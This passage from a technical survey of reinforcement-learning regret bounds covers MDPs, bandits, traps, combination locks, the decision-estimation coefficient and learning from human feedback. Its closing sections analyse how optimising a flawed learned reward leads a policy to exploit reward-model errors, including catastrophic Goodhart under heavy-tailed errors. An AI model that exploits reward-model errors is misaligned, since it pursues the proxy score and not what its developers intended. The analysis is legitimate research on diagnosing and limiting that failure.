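Chen and colleagues reach the same rate with a simpler MDP that has only two states. One gives a reward of 1 per step, but every action there has a probability of about 1/H of moving the agent to the other state, which gives no reward for the rest of the episode. At each step, one action has a probability that is lower by ε/H², and it may be a different action each time. Choosing another action reduces expected reward by up to ε/H, which is the ε/H² difference in probability times the H reward that could be lost. Over H steps, this adds up to a loss of order ε per episode.

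Because the risks are small, the agent learns little from each try. The KL divergence per try is of order (ε/H²)²/(1/H) = ε²/H³, so the agent needs about AH³/ε² episodes to find the best actions. Over K episodes, it therefore cannot detect a difference of ε = √(AH³/K), and its total regret is of order Kε = √(AH³K). If there are S/2 separate copies of this MDP and each episode starts in a random copy, the agent has S/2 such problems to solve, with about 2K/S episodes for each, and the total regret rises to order √(SAH³K).

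Chen and colleagues' bound also holds for small K, where it is of order HK. So in the worst case, an agent loses a constant fraction of the maximum in each of roughly the first SAH episodes. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is 800 episodes.

If transitions are the same at every step, it no longer matters when the agent leaves the waiting state. There are only about SA combinations to test, and the lower bound drops to order H√(SAK).

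T is the number of steps in some papers and the number of episodes in others, so the same expression can mean different bounds. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the episodic lower bound as √(H²SAT), with T as the number of steps, which equals √(SAH³K). Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use the same expression for problems with unchanging transitions, but their T is the number of episodes, so it equals H√(SAK). They also write that the optimistic Q-learning of Jin and colleagues reaches their lower bound of √(H³SAT). But Jin and colleagues use T for steps, so their best bound in terms of episodes is √(SAH⁴K), which is larger than the lower bound by a factor of √H.

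### Problems that never restart

For continuing problems, Jaksch and colleagues proved a lower bound of order √(DSAT) in 2010, where D is the diameter. Osband and Van Roy derived a similar bound from a two-state MDP in which the reward per step is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0.

A simple version of the construction has two states, with reward 1 per step in state 1 and 0 in the other. The agent moves from either state to the other with probability 1/D at each step, so it spends half its time in each. One action in state 1 lowers the probability of leaving to 1/D − ε, which raises the long-run average reward from 0.5 to about 0.5 + εD/4. The KL divergence between this action and the others is of order ε²D per try, and each action gets about T/(2A) tries, so the agent cannot reliably detect an ε of about √(A/(DT)). It then loses about εDT/4, which is of order √(DAT). With D = 100, four actions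 and a million steps, the best action lowers the probability of leaving from 1 percent to 0.98 percent, and an agent that never finds it loses about 5,000 in total reward. Joining S/2 copies of this problem multiplies the bound by a factor of order √S.

Bartlett and Tewari claimed a larger lower bound in 2009, of order D√(SAT), which would be ten times as large for D = 100. Their D was the one-way diameter, the expected time to reach the best-placed state from the worst-placed one. Osband and Van Roy tried to complete the proof using the two-state MDP. They let the chances of falling and recovering take any values and found that the bound never grew faster than √D. They suspect that the original proof sketch double-counted future losses, as described earlier.

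The failed proof left the claim open, so Osband and Van Roy stated the opposite as a conjecture, that some algorithm achieves √(DSAT) up to logarithmic factors. The FOCUS algorithm of Zamir and colleagues settles the question for long runs. Its regret is of order √(span · SAT) up to logarithmic factors, and the span is never larger than either diameter, so no lower bound of order D√(SAT) can hold.

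### A fixed problem: the Lai–Robbins bound

In the hard problems above, the gap between the arms shrinks as the number of rounds T grows. On a fixed bandit problem, UCB's regret grows only like log T. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no algorithm can improve on logarithmic growth if it works reasonably well on every problem, which usually means that its regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T. The condition is needed because an agent that always pulls arm 1 has no regret when arm 1 is best.

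The two-world argument proves this too. Keep d fixed this time, and use the exact KL divergence, 2d² · E₁[N], instead of replacing E₁[N] with T. Rearranging the inequality for the two regrets gives

E₁[N] ≥ (1/(2d²)) · log(dT / (4(Regret₁ + Regret₂)))

If both regrets grow more slowly than any power of T, the logarithm on the right is close to log T when T is large. The agent must therefore pull the inferior arm at least about log T/(2d²) times in world 1. It needs these pulls to rule out world 2, where rarely pulling arm 2 would add d to its regret in almost every round.

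We can improve the constant by making arm 2 only slightly better than arm 1 in world 2. Its mean then moves by just over d instead of 2d, so each pull reveals about a quarter as much, and the agent needs about 2 log T/d² pulls. In general, with P_a as the reward distribution of arm a and P* as that of the best arm, the Lai–Robbins bound is

lim inf Regret(T)/log T ≥ Σ_{a: Δ(a)>0} Δ(a) / KL(P_a ‖ P*)

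as T grows. For Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1, each term equals 2/Δ(a). If the gaps are 0.1 and 0.5, as in the earlier example with three arms, the sum is 24, which corresponds to a regret of about 330 at a million rounds. UCB's guarantee for the same problem was about 3,590. (The Lai–Robbins bound holds only in the limit, so 330 is a guide rather than a strict minimum.)

Less noisy rewards make the problem easier. If the two arms are coins that land heads 60 and 70 percent of the time, the gap is again 0.1, but the term in the sum is 4.4 instead of 20.

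### Why √T and log T don't conflict

The worst-case bound applies to the hardest problem for a given number of rounds T, while the Lai–Robbins bound applies to a fixed problem as T grows.

The following table shows how regret depends on the gap when an agent plays two Gaussian arms for a million rounds.

| Gap | Regret if every pull is wrong | Lai–Robbins rate, 2 log T/gap | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
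| 0.0001 | 100 | 276,310 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 27,631 | 1,000 |
| 0.005 | 5,000 | 5,526 | 5,000 |
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 553 | 553 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 55 | 55 |

When the gap is tiny, the agent can't find the better arm, but its mistakes add little regret, and when the gap is large, it finds the better arm quickly. Regret is therefore highest at an intermediate gap, about 0.005. With 100 million rounds, the gap with the highest regret falls to about 0.0006, and the peak regret rises from about 5,300 to about 61,000. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the peak grows like √T, although the regret for any fixed gap eventually grows only like log T. UCB achieves both rates, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

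### Fixed problems with many states

In an MDP, the agent may have to give up reward to reach a state it needs to learn about. This doesn't matter if every policy keeps returning to every state. For continuing problems of that kind, Burnetas and Katehakis proved in 1997 that the best possible regret is roughly the sum of (log T)/gap over states and actions, much as in a bandit.

Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2021), in *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*, prove a lower bound for episodic problems without this assumption. The bound is log K times the solution of an optimisation problem. It asks how often an agent should visit each state, action and step to lose as little as possible, subject to two constraints:

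- The visits must be sufficient to rule out every alternative MDP that looks the same to an agent following an optimal policy but has different optimal policies.
- Some mix of policies must be able to produce those visits, given the transition probabilities.

A tree that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2021 shows how much the second constraint matters. The tree has 1,023 states. The agent makes 9 left-or-right choices and then takes one of 4 actions at the end of the branch. A single action at the end of one branch gives an average reward of ε, and everything else gives none. On the path to that reward, 12 wrong actions each have a gap of ε. Off the path, every gap is zero because the agent can no longer earn a reward.

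An agent that goes to another branch gives up ε in reward in that episode, and it has about 2,000 actions to check. With the second constraint, the lower bound is therefore at least about 4,092 log K/ε, or SA log K/ε. Without that constraint, the agent could test actions on all the other branches without losing reward, and the bound would be about 24 log K/ε.

These figures apply to algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of K on every problem. If an algorithm guarantees only that its regret grows no faster than √K, the bound is half as large. Tirinzoni and colleagues also assume that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often.

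Simchowitz and Jamieson showed that certain optimistic algorithms can't avoid a term that depends on the smallest gap. The tree example shows that no algorithm can avoid this term on some problems. Tirinzoni and colleagues find that on other problems the smallest gap doesn't affect the lower bound. For example, a choice between actions of nearly equal value may not matter in a state that optimal policies never visit, since the agent only needs to learn that going there is a mistake.

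### Where the bounds meet

The worst-case rates now match in the main settings where the number of states and actions is finite. The table leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Best possible worst-case rate | An algorithm that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | √(AT) | UCB |
| Episodes, transitions may change with the step | √(SAH³K) | MVP, for any number of episodes |
| Episodes, same transitions at every step | H√(SAK) | UCB-VI, after a long initial phase |
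| Continuing problem with average reward | √(span · SAT) | FOCUS, after an initial phase |

The number of episodes an agent needs to find a good policy is also known up to logarithmic factors. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove that if transitions may change with the step, finding a policy with a gap of at most ε with probability 1 − δ can take at least

SAH³ · log(1/δ) / (3,456ε²)

episodes on average. Another algorithm, BPI-UCBVI, matches this rate. High confidence therefore costs only a factor of log(1/δ), far less than the 1/δ² that comes from recommending one of the learner's past policies at random.

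The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate but can still be far apart. In the example with 24 states, the lower bound on regret after a million episodes is about 14,000. MVP's theorem guarantees only that the regret will not exceed 12 million, the largest amount possible. The true value could be anywhere between these figures, and narrowing the range would require better constants.

Gaps also remain in the rates themselves. Chen and colleagues call it an important open question whether any model-free algorithm, such as optimistic Q-learning, can achieve the best rate for every number of episodes while keeping its memory advantage.

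Discounted problems are hard to compare with the rest. The lower bounds that Darwiche Domingues and colleagues cite for them are PAC bounds. In the worst case, an agent acts more than ε below the optimum in at least about SA log(1/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²) steps. This doesn't directly give a regret rate, and regret is awkward to define here. With rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted total from the starting state is at most 1/(1 − γ), so regret measured from the start stops growing almost at once. Researchers can instead add up how far the agent falls short of the optimum from each state it reaches, but this can miss earlier mistakes, as in the example with two rooms.

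All the rates in the table except the bandit rate grow with the number of states, which in many problems grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent can get through the tree in a third of the episode. If the tree is deeper than that, the lower bound becomes exponential in H.

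## Problems in which low regret is out of reach

Sublinear regret requires an agent that can try an action, see the result and choose differently next time. In some problems the agent gets only one try, and in others it has too many possibilities to test. Its regret can then grow linearly with time, or stay near the maximum for exponentially many episodes in H, even if every reward it observes is correct.

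### Traps

Suppose an agent can go through a red door or a blue door, and cannot go back through either. In world 1, the room behind the red door gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the room behind the blue door gives no reward. In world 2, the rooms are swapped.

The agent has no information about which world it is in before it chooses, so it picks red with the same probability p in both. Over T steps, its expected regret is (1 − p)T in world 1 and pT in world 2. These add up to T, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in one of the worlds. This two-world argument needs no statistics, because the agent sees the same data in both worlds until it chooses and can't use what it learns afterwards.

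Waiting doesn't help. If the agent can stay outside for a reward of 0.5 per step, each step it waits adds 0.5 to its regret in both worlds, and the two regrets still add up to T. A prior helps only in part. An agent that is 90 percent sure the red door is the better one has a Bayesian regret of T/10, which is still linear in T.

Kosoy (2019) gives a similar example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* and defines a trap as a state that forces linear regret once the agent reaches it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls a class of problems learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret on it. Reinforcement learning in general is not learnable by that definition because of traps.

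### Resets and recoverable mistakes

Returning the agent to the doors every H steps makes the problem easy, but it requires being able to undo everything the agent has done. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret in sufficiently general episodic problems eventually enter every trap they encounter. Entering traps is acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery, and a simulator may omit the details that make an action dangerous.

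For problems without resets, researchers usually assume that mistakes are recoverable. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) makes this assumption by requiring that some policy lead from any state to any other in finite expected time, so the diameter D is finite.

A finite diameter can still be enormous. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) studies problems with S states in which the diameter is at least of order S^(S−2), or about 100 million for ten states. For an agent with limited time, a very slow recovery is little better than a trap. An agent that leaves a bad state with probability 1 in 100 million per step has about a 1 percent chance of getting out within a million steps.

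### Asking for help

One question to somebody who knows the doors would reduce the agent's regret from T/2 to zero. In Kosoy's version of this idea, the agent may delegate any action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small probability ε of taking the best long-term action. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and proceeds as follows:

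1. At the start of each interval, it chooses a policy by posterior sampling from these hypotheses.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action here under every hypothesis still in play. If so, the action is safe, and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise it delegates.
4. After each step, it updates the probabilities of the hypotheses and discards those that have become too unlikely.

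An agent that delegates every action can still have linear regret. For example, an advisor who picks arms at random in a bandit, where no action is a trap, meets both conditions. The agent has to learn from the advisor which actions are safe, and then work out for itself which of them are good.

Kosoy uses discounted rewards, so the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ). The bounds are of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4) for regret and (1 − γ)^(−1/4) for the number of delegations. With a horizon of 100 million steps, these terms are one million and 100. But both bounds also contain a factor of at least N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is at least 1,000, which makes the regret bound larger than the horizon.

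A finite list of hypotheses is a strong assumption, and so is a finite set of states, since a car or a surgical robot never meets exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows infinitely many situations. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Every action carries some risk of catastrophe, and the agent can't observe that risk. Regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all T rounds safely minus the agent's. The paper assumes that copying the mentor's action from another input adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two inputs, so the mentor's answer for one input is useful for nearby ones.

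Even so, they prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret tends to 1. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never does.

An example shows why. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that averages 1 in 40,000, which is within the limit for L = 1. The agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. If it asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it asks none in at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess in those sections and is wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

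The safe action in this example can change arbitrarily from section to section. If the mentor's policy instead belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary prediction problems, the regret tends to zero while the agent asks the mentor less and less often. The agent learns to predict the mentor's action and follows its prediction if the mentor has chosen the same action for a similar input; otherwise, it asks. The prediction algorithm rarely makes mistakes, and the similarity check ensures that each mistake is nearly harmless.

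Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this result to MDPs with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. An irreversible mistake can cost up to T, so the total expected damage must shrink as T grows. Their algorithm keeps it at about T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Multiplying by T gives a regret of about

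T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

and the number of questions is of the same order. This is sublinear, but only just. If one number describes the state, the average loss per step falls to 1 percent after 100 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten numbers, it takes 10^44 steps.

The agent must also be able to measure the distance between states exactly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They measure regret against the mentor's performance, so an agent with zero regret may be no better than a mediocre mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor.

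### The combination lock

An agent may be unable to achieve low regret even when it can restart as often as it likes. One example is a lock that takes a sequence of H actions, with A choices at each step. One sequence gives a reward of 1 at the end, and the others give nothing. Before the end, the agent gets no sign of whether its actions so far were right.

A failed attempt rules out only one sequence, so after n episodes the agent has found the right one with probability at most n/A^H. With A = 2 and H = 30, there are 1,073,741,824 sequences, so an even chance of success takes 536,870,912 episodes, or 16 billion steps. At one episode per second, that is 17 years. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) proves that A^H/2 episodes are enough for any deterministic problem and that in the worst case every algorithm needs at least A^H/2 − 1.

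If the code is random, every agent has an expected regret of at least 999,500, out of a possible 1,000,000, in the first million episodes.

The lock is much easier if the agent can see when it has made a wrong move, because it can then find the code one action at a time. With two actions per step, it needs only about 30 failed episodes. It still has to explore deliberately. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* traces a lock of this kind back to Koenig and Simmons and shows that Q-learning without bonuses, started from estimates of zero, doesn't change any estimate until it happens to take the whole correct path.

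When nothing shows progress, an MDP for the lock needs a separate state for each sequence of actions so far, or more than a billion states. MVP's regret bound of √(SAH³K) still applies, but with that many states it is no better than the trivial bound for any realistic number of episodes.

### Hidden states

Two states per step are enough to build the same lock if the agent can't see which state it is in. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the observation the agent receives at each step may not identify the state.

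The lock in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016) has a good state and a bad state at each step, and both produce the same observation. The right action keeps the agent in the good state, and a wrong one sends it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. Only the final reward carries information, so the problem is equivalent to a bandit with A^H arms. If that reward is random and the right sequence raises its probability by only ε, the agent needs on the order of A^H/ε² episodes. For the 30-step lock and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 billion episodes.

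This result concerns the number of episodes needed to find a good policy. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) notes that such results don't translate directly into bounds on cumulative regret, and modifies the lock to prove a regret bound.

The difficulty depends on how long the state stays hidden. In *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022), an agent that gets no useful observation until step m needs on the order of A^(m−1) samples. With two actions, that is 16 for m = 5 and 537 million for m = 30. Observations that reveal the state sooner therefore greatly reduce the number of samples needed, but they don't remove the difficulty altogether. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) combines a lock with the tree of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues to prove lower bounds for problems whose observations reveal the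 hidden states.

### Large state spaces

Observations can also be useless because the agent never sees the same one twice, as with camera images. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a lock in which the good state appears as one of 2^H observations and the bad state as one of 2^(2H).

The paper proves that learning from a reasonable number of samples can be impossible even with a simulator. If an agent could start just before the last step of an ordinary lock, it could find the last action, then the one before it, and so on. But the agent has to name an observation to start from, and with H = 30, an observation chosen at random belongs to the good state only about once in a billion tries. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) studies agents that can start an episode from a broad range of states. In its lock, the same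 code repeats in every block of steps, and the rewards are arranged so that an agent starting midway still can't learn the code one action at a time.

Agents facing many states must therefore generalise from the states they have seen to others, which researchers call function approximation. The simplest form describes each state and action by a list of d numbers, the features φ(s, a), and assumes that the optimal action values are linear in them:

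Q*_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h

The agent knows the features and has to learn only the d weights in θ_h for each step. In ordinary linear regression, a number of samples proportional to d would be enough.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020), by Weisz and colleagues, proves that an agent can need exponentially many samples even when it has a simulator and the optimal action-value function, Q*, is linear in known features. Regression requires noisy measurements of the function being fitted. Q* is the expected return when the agent behaves optimally after the current action, so an agent that doesn't yet know how to behave optimally can't measure it. The proof hides one special action among exponentially many, and the expected number of queries needed to find it is proportional to the number of candidates.

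In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) list the amount of data needed with d features as 2^d, or only d if the problem is deterministic. With 50 features, that is about 10^15 versus 50. Without randomness, an episode with less reward than predicted gives the agent an exact equation that its old weights violate, and there can be at most d independent such equations for each step of an episode.

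A linear MDP makes a stronger assumption, under which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in the features:

R_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w_h and P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ_h(s′)

For any estimate V of later values, the expected value of the next state is then

Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) = φ(s, a) · Σ_{s′} μ_h(s′)V(s′)

which is again linear in the features, whether or not V is correct. The agent can therefore work backwards by linear regression even while its estimates are poor.

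The best possible regret for linear MDPs with d features is of order d√K over K episodes, leaving out logarithms and powers of H, so it grows like √T and doesn't depend on the number of states. With 50 features and a million episodes, d√K is 50,000, or 0.05 per episode. Every finite MDP is linear if we give each state–action pair its own feature, but then d = SA and the bound depends on the number of states again. Keeping d small requires a short list of features that predicts the probability of every possible next state, and few real problems come with such a list.

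### The decision-estimation coefficient

Foster and colleagues propose a single measure of difficulty for all problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses a policy and observes the outcome. The agent knows a class 𝓜 of models that contains the true one. Write J_M(π) for the value of policy π in model M, and π_M for the best policy in M. Given a current guess M̄, the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) is

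dec_γ(𝓜, M̄) = min_p max_{M∈𝓜} E_{π∼p}[J_M(π_M) − J_M(π) − γ · D²(M(π), M̄(π))]

The agent draws its policy from a distribution p, chosen to do well against the worst model M in the class. The first two terms are the agent's regret if M is the true model. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√p₁ − √p₂)², between the outcomes that M and M̄ predict for the chosen policy. It is large when running the policy would show that the guess M̄ is wrong. γ sets how much regret the agent accepts in exchange for this information. The DEC of the class, dec_γ(𝓜), is the value for the worst guess M̄.

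For a lock, let M̄ be a model in which no sequence earns a reward. If the agent tries the code of some lock M with probability q, its expected regret is 1 − q. The two models differ only in the reward for that code, where the squared distance is 2, so the expression equals 1 − (1 + 2γ)q. The agent does best by trying every code with equal probability, q = 1/A^H. For the 30-step lock, the DEC stays close to 1 until γ reaches hundreds of millions. For an ordinary bandit with A arms, it is of order A/γ.

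The definition leads directly to an algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions. In each episode, the agent estimates the model from its data, uses the estimate as M̄ and draws a policy from the minimising distribution p. By definition, its expected regret in that episode is at most the DEC plus γ times the expected squared error of the estimate. Summing over K episodes gives

Regret(K) ≤ K · dec_γ(𝓜) + γ · Est(K)

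where Est(K) is the total squared error, at most about log|𝓜| for a finite class. For a bandit, the right-hand side is about KA/γ + γ log|𝓜|. The best γ makes this 2√(AK log|𝓜|), which is the familiar √(AK) times an extra factor.

Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds for every algorithm. In simplified form, for any γ, regret is at least on the order of the smaller of K · dec_γ and γ. When the DEC is A/γ, setting γ = √(AK) gives a lower bound of order √(AK). The table shows the lower bound in other cases, omitting logarithms and powers of H.

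| Setting | Lower bound from the DEC | Best possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with A arms | √(AK) | √(AK) |
| Linear bandit, d features | √(dK) | d√K |
| Linear MDP, d features | √(dK) | d√K |
| Linear Q* | 2^d | 2^d |
| Linear Q*, deterministic | d | d |

The main gap in the theory appears in the two linear settings where the bounds differ. With 100 features, the lower bound is too small by a factor of ten. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) explains that the proof compares only two models at a time, so it misses the regret from estimating many unknown weights at once. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) narrows other gaps between the bounds but does not remove the estimation term.

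The theory also assumes that the true model is in the class, and its upper bounds are generally tight only for agents that learn a model rather than action values alone. It assumes that each episode is a fresh draw from the same model, so it doesn't cover the example of the two doors. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* describes the theory of single decisions as essentially complete for worst-case questions, and long-horizon problems as the current frontier.

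### Too little data or too little computing power

Traps, locks and linear Q* are statistically hard problems, meaning that their lower bounds hold even for agents with unlimited computing power, because the data don't contain the answer. A problem is computationally hard if the data do contain the answer but no fast algorithm can extract it. For example, a lock might have its code printed on the front as a logical puzzle with a single solution. An agent with enough time to solve the puzzle could open the lock on its first attempt.

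*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns this idea into a theorem about deterministic problems with a fixed number of actions, where the optimal state values and action values are both linear in known features. A number of samples polynomial in the size of the problem is enough to find a good policy. But the paper shows how to translate a logical formula with at most one solution into such a problem, so that a fast learning algorithm would also solve the formula. Therefore no algorithm can learn these problems in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists believe is false. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthens the lower bound on running time to one exponential in the number of features and the horizon, under a stronger conjecture about how hard such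 formulas are to solve.

Requiring more of the values to be linear doesn't necessarily help. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) assumes that the action values of every policy in a given class are linear, not just those of the optimal policy. For one such class, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best is still NP-hard.

Computational results of this kind depend on unproven conjectures, and a faster algorithm for logical formulas would overturn them. The count of 537 million episodes for the 30-step lock holds whether or not those conjectures are true, and however fast the computer is.

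## When the reward is learned: small average error and large regret

The bounds so far assume that the agent knows the true reward or observes it with noise that averages out. In RLHF, the agent trains on an estimate R̂, and its regret under the true reward R depends on where R̂ is wrong.

### A small error everywhere

Suppose R̂ is within e of R for every state, action and step. An episode has H steps, so the value of any policy differs by at most He between the two rewards. Let π̂ be optimal for R̂. Its suboptimality gap under the true reward splits into three parts:

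J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) = [J_R(π*) − J_R̂(π*)] + [J_R̂(π*) − J_R̂(π̂)] + [J_R̂(π̂) − J_R(π̂)]

The first and last brackets are at most He each. The middle one is never positive, because π̂ is optimal for R̂. So

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ 2He

A one-step problem shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Two actions have true rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the learned reward R̂ estimates them as 0.54 and 0.56, so each estimate is off by 0.06, in opposite directions. The agent picks the second action and loses 0.1, close to the bound of 0.12.

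This guarantee requires R̂ to be accurate for every answer a language model could give, including answers no annotator has seen. But developers can check only the average error on answers they have sampled.

### A small error on average

Suppose the reference policy gives one bad answer to a prompt with probability 0.001. The bad answer has a true reward of 0, but its learned reward R̂ is 1. All other answers have a true reward of 0.9, and R̂ is correct for them. The average error under the reference policy is 0.001. A policy that maximises R̂ always gives the bad answer, so its regret is 0.9.

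With a KL penalty of inverse strength η, the probability of the bad answer follows from the formula for the optimal policy:

π_η(bad) = 1 / (1 + 999 · exp(−0.1η))

| η | Probability of the bad answer | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the reference policy) | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.129 | 0.913 | 0.784 | 0.116 |
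| 100 | 0.957 | 0.996 | 0.039 | 0.861 |

A strong penalty keeps the loss small, but no value of η improves on the reference policy. Other optimisation methods can also select the same answer. Best-of-n sampling, for example, draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. The loss is about 0.009 with n = 10 and 0.57 with n = 1,000.

The proof of the 2He bound shows what went wrong. Without the assumption of a small error everywhere, it gives

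J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ E_{π*}[R − R̂] + E_{π̂}[R̂ − R]

Both averages are over answers that the reference policy may rarely give. Coverage measures how rarely. In its simplest form, it is the largest ratio

C(π) = max_y π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

If the average absolute error under the reference policy is ε, the average error under π is at most C(π) · ε, and the loss is at most (C(π*) + C(π̂)) · ε. In the example, one optimal policy is the reference policy with the bad answer removed, so C(π*) is about 1. But C(π̂) is 1,000, so an average error of 0.001 under the reference policy becomes an average error of 1 under π̂. For problems with several steps, the ratio compares how often the policies visit each state and action, like the ratio in Kakade and Langford's bound.

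### Pessimism

Developers can't know C(π̂) in advance, because π̂ depends on the errors in R̂. Pessimism removes it from the bound. Suppose the data give a lower confidence bound L(π) on the value of every policy, and the learner chooses the policy with the highest L. If all the bounds hold, then J_R(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*), and therefore

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ J_R(π*) − L(π*)

UCB can add a bonus for uncertainty because trying an action corrects the estimate. A learner with a fixed dataset can't try actions to correct its estimates, so it should subtract a penalty for uncertainty instead. Its loss then depends only on how precisely the data determine the value of an optimal policy.

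Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply pessimism to human comparisons. They assume a linear reward, R(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), with known features φ and d unknown weights θ, and annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model. They also construct a case with four actions, true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9) and n comparisons in which maximum likelihood without pessimism fails.

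| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with action 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with action 1, one with action 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | One with action 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | None |

Action 4 is the best. But with probability 0.27, the annotator makes a mistake in the single comparison between actions 2 and 3 and prefers action 2. Nothing else in the data bears on the first weight, so its estimate comes out positive, and action 1 or 2 appears to be the best. Either choice loses at least 1. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 however many times annotators compare actions 1 and 2. (One step of the proof assumes n > 500.)

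The pessimistic learner handles this case well, even though action 4 was never compared with any other action. Actions 4 and 3 differ by the same features as actions 1 and 2, so the n − 1 comparisons of 1 and 2 also show how much better 4 is than 3. Measured relative to action 3, the learner's uncertainty about action 4 shrinks like 1/√n, while its uncertainty about actions 1 and 2 doesn't shrink because it rests on one comparison. After the learner subtracts these uncertainties, its regret is at most of order log(1/δ)/√n with probability 1 − δ.

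In general, Zhu and colleagues measure coverage by a matrix of the feature differences that annotators compared:

Σ = (1/n) · Σ_i (φ(x_i, y_i) − φ(x_i, y′_i))(φ(x_i, y_i) − φ(x_i, y′_i))ᵀ

The coverage coefficient is the length of Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v), where φ̄ is the average feature vector of an optimal policy and v is a reference vector, such as the features of a common answer. It is large when good answers differ from common ones in a direction that the comparisons rarely tested. If rewards are bounded, the pessimistic learner's loss is at most of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n) times this coefficient. No method can improve the dependence on d, n and coverage by more than a constant factor.

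Nobody can compute these confidence bounds exactly for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty serves as a rough substitute because it keeps the policy near answers the data cover. Pessimism also fails if the confidence bounds are wrong, for example because annotators share a bias.

### What a KL penalty can guarantee

A general inequality shows how far the KL divergence limits the damage from errors in R̂. Write h(y) = |R̂(x, y) − R(x, y)|. For every λ > 0,

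E_π[h] ≤ (1/λ) · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_{π_ref}[exp(λh)]]

In the example with one bad answer, the policy for η = 10 has a KL divergence of about 0.001. Setting λ = 1 bounds its average error by 0.0027, which is exactly the probability of the bad answer.

The last term depends only on the reference policy, but it gives large errors exponentially more weight than the average error does. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, this term is infinite for every λ and the inequality gives no finite bound.

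*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

Suppose R̂ overestimates the reward of an answer from the reference policy by more than t with probability 1/t³, for t ≥ 1. Another policy can give an answer with an error above a million once in every 100,000 answers, and otherwise behave like the reference policy. This raises the average learned reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, raising the average error by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 12.2.

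If the true reward is light-tailed, it hardly changes under such a policy, because almost all the answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

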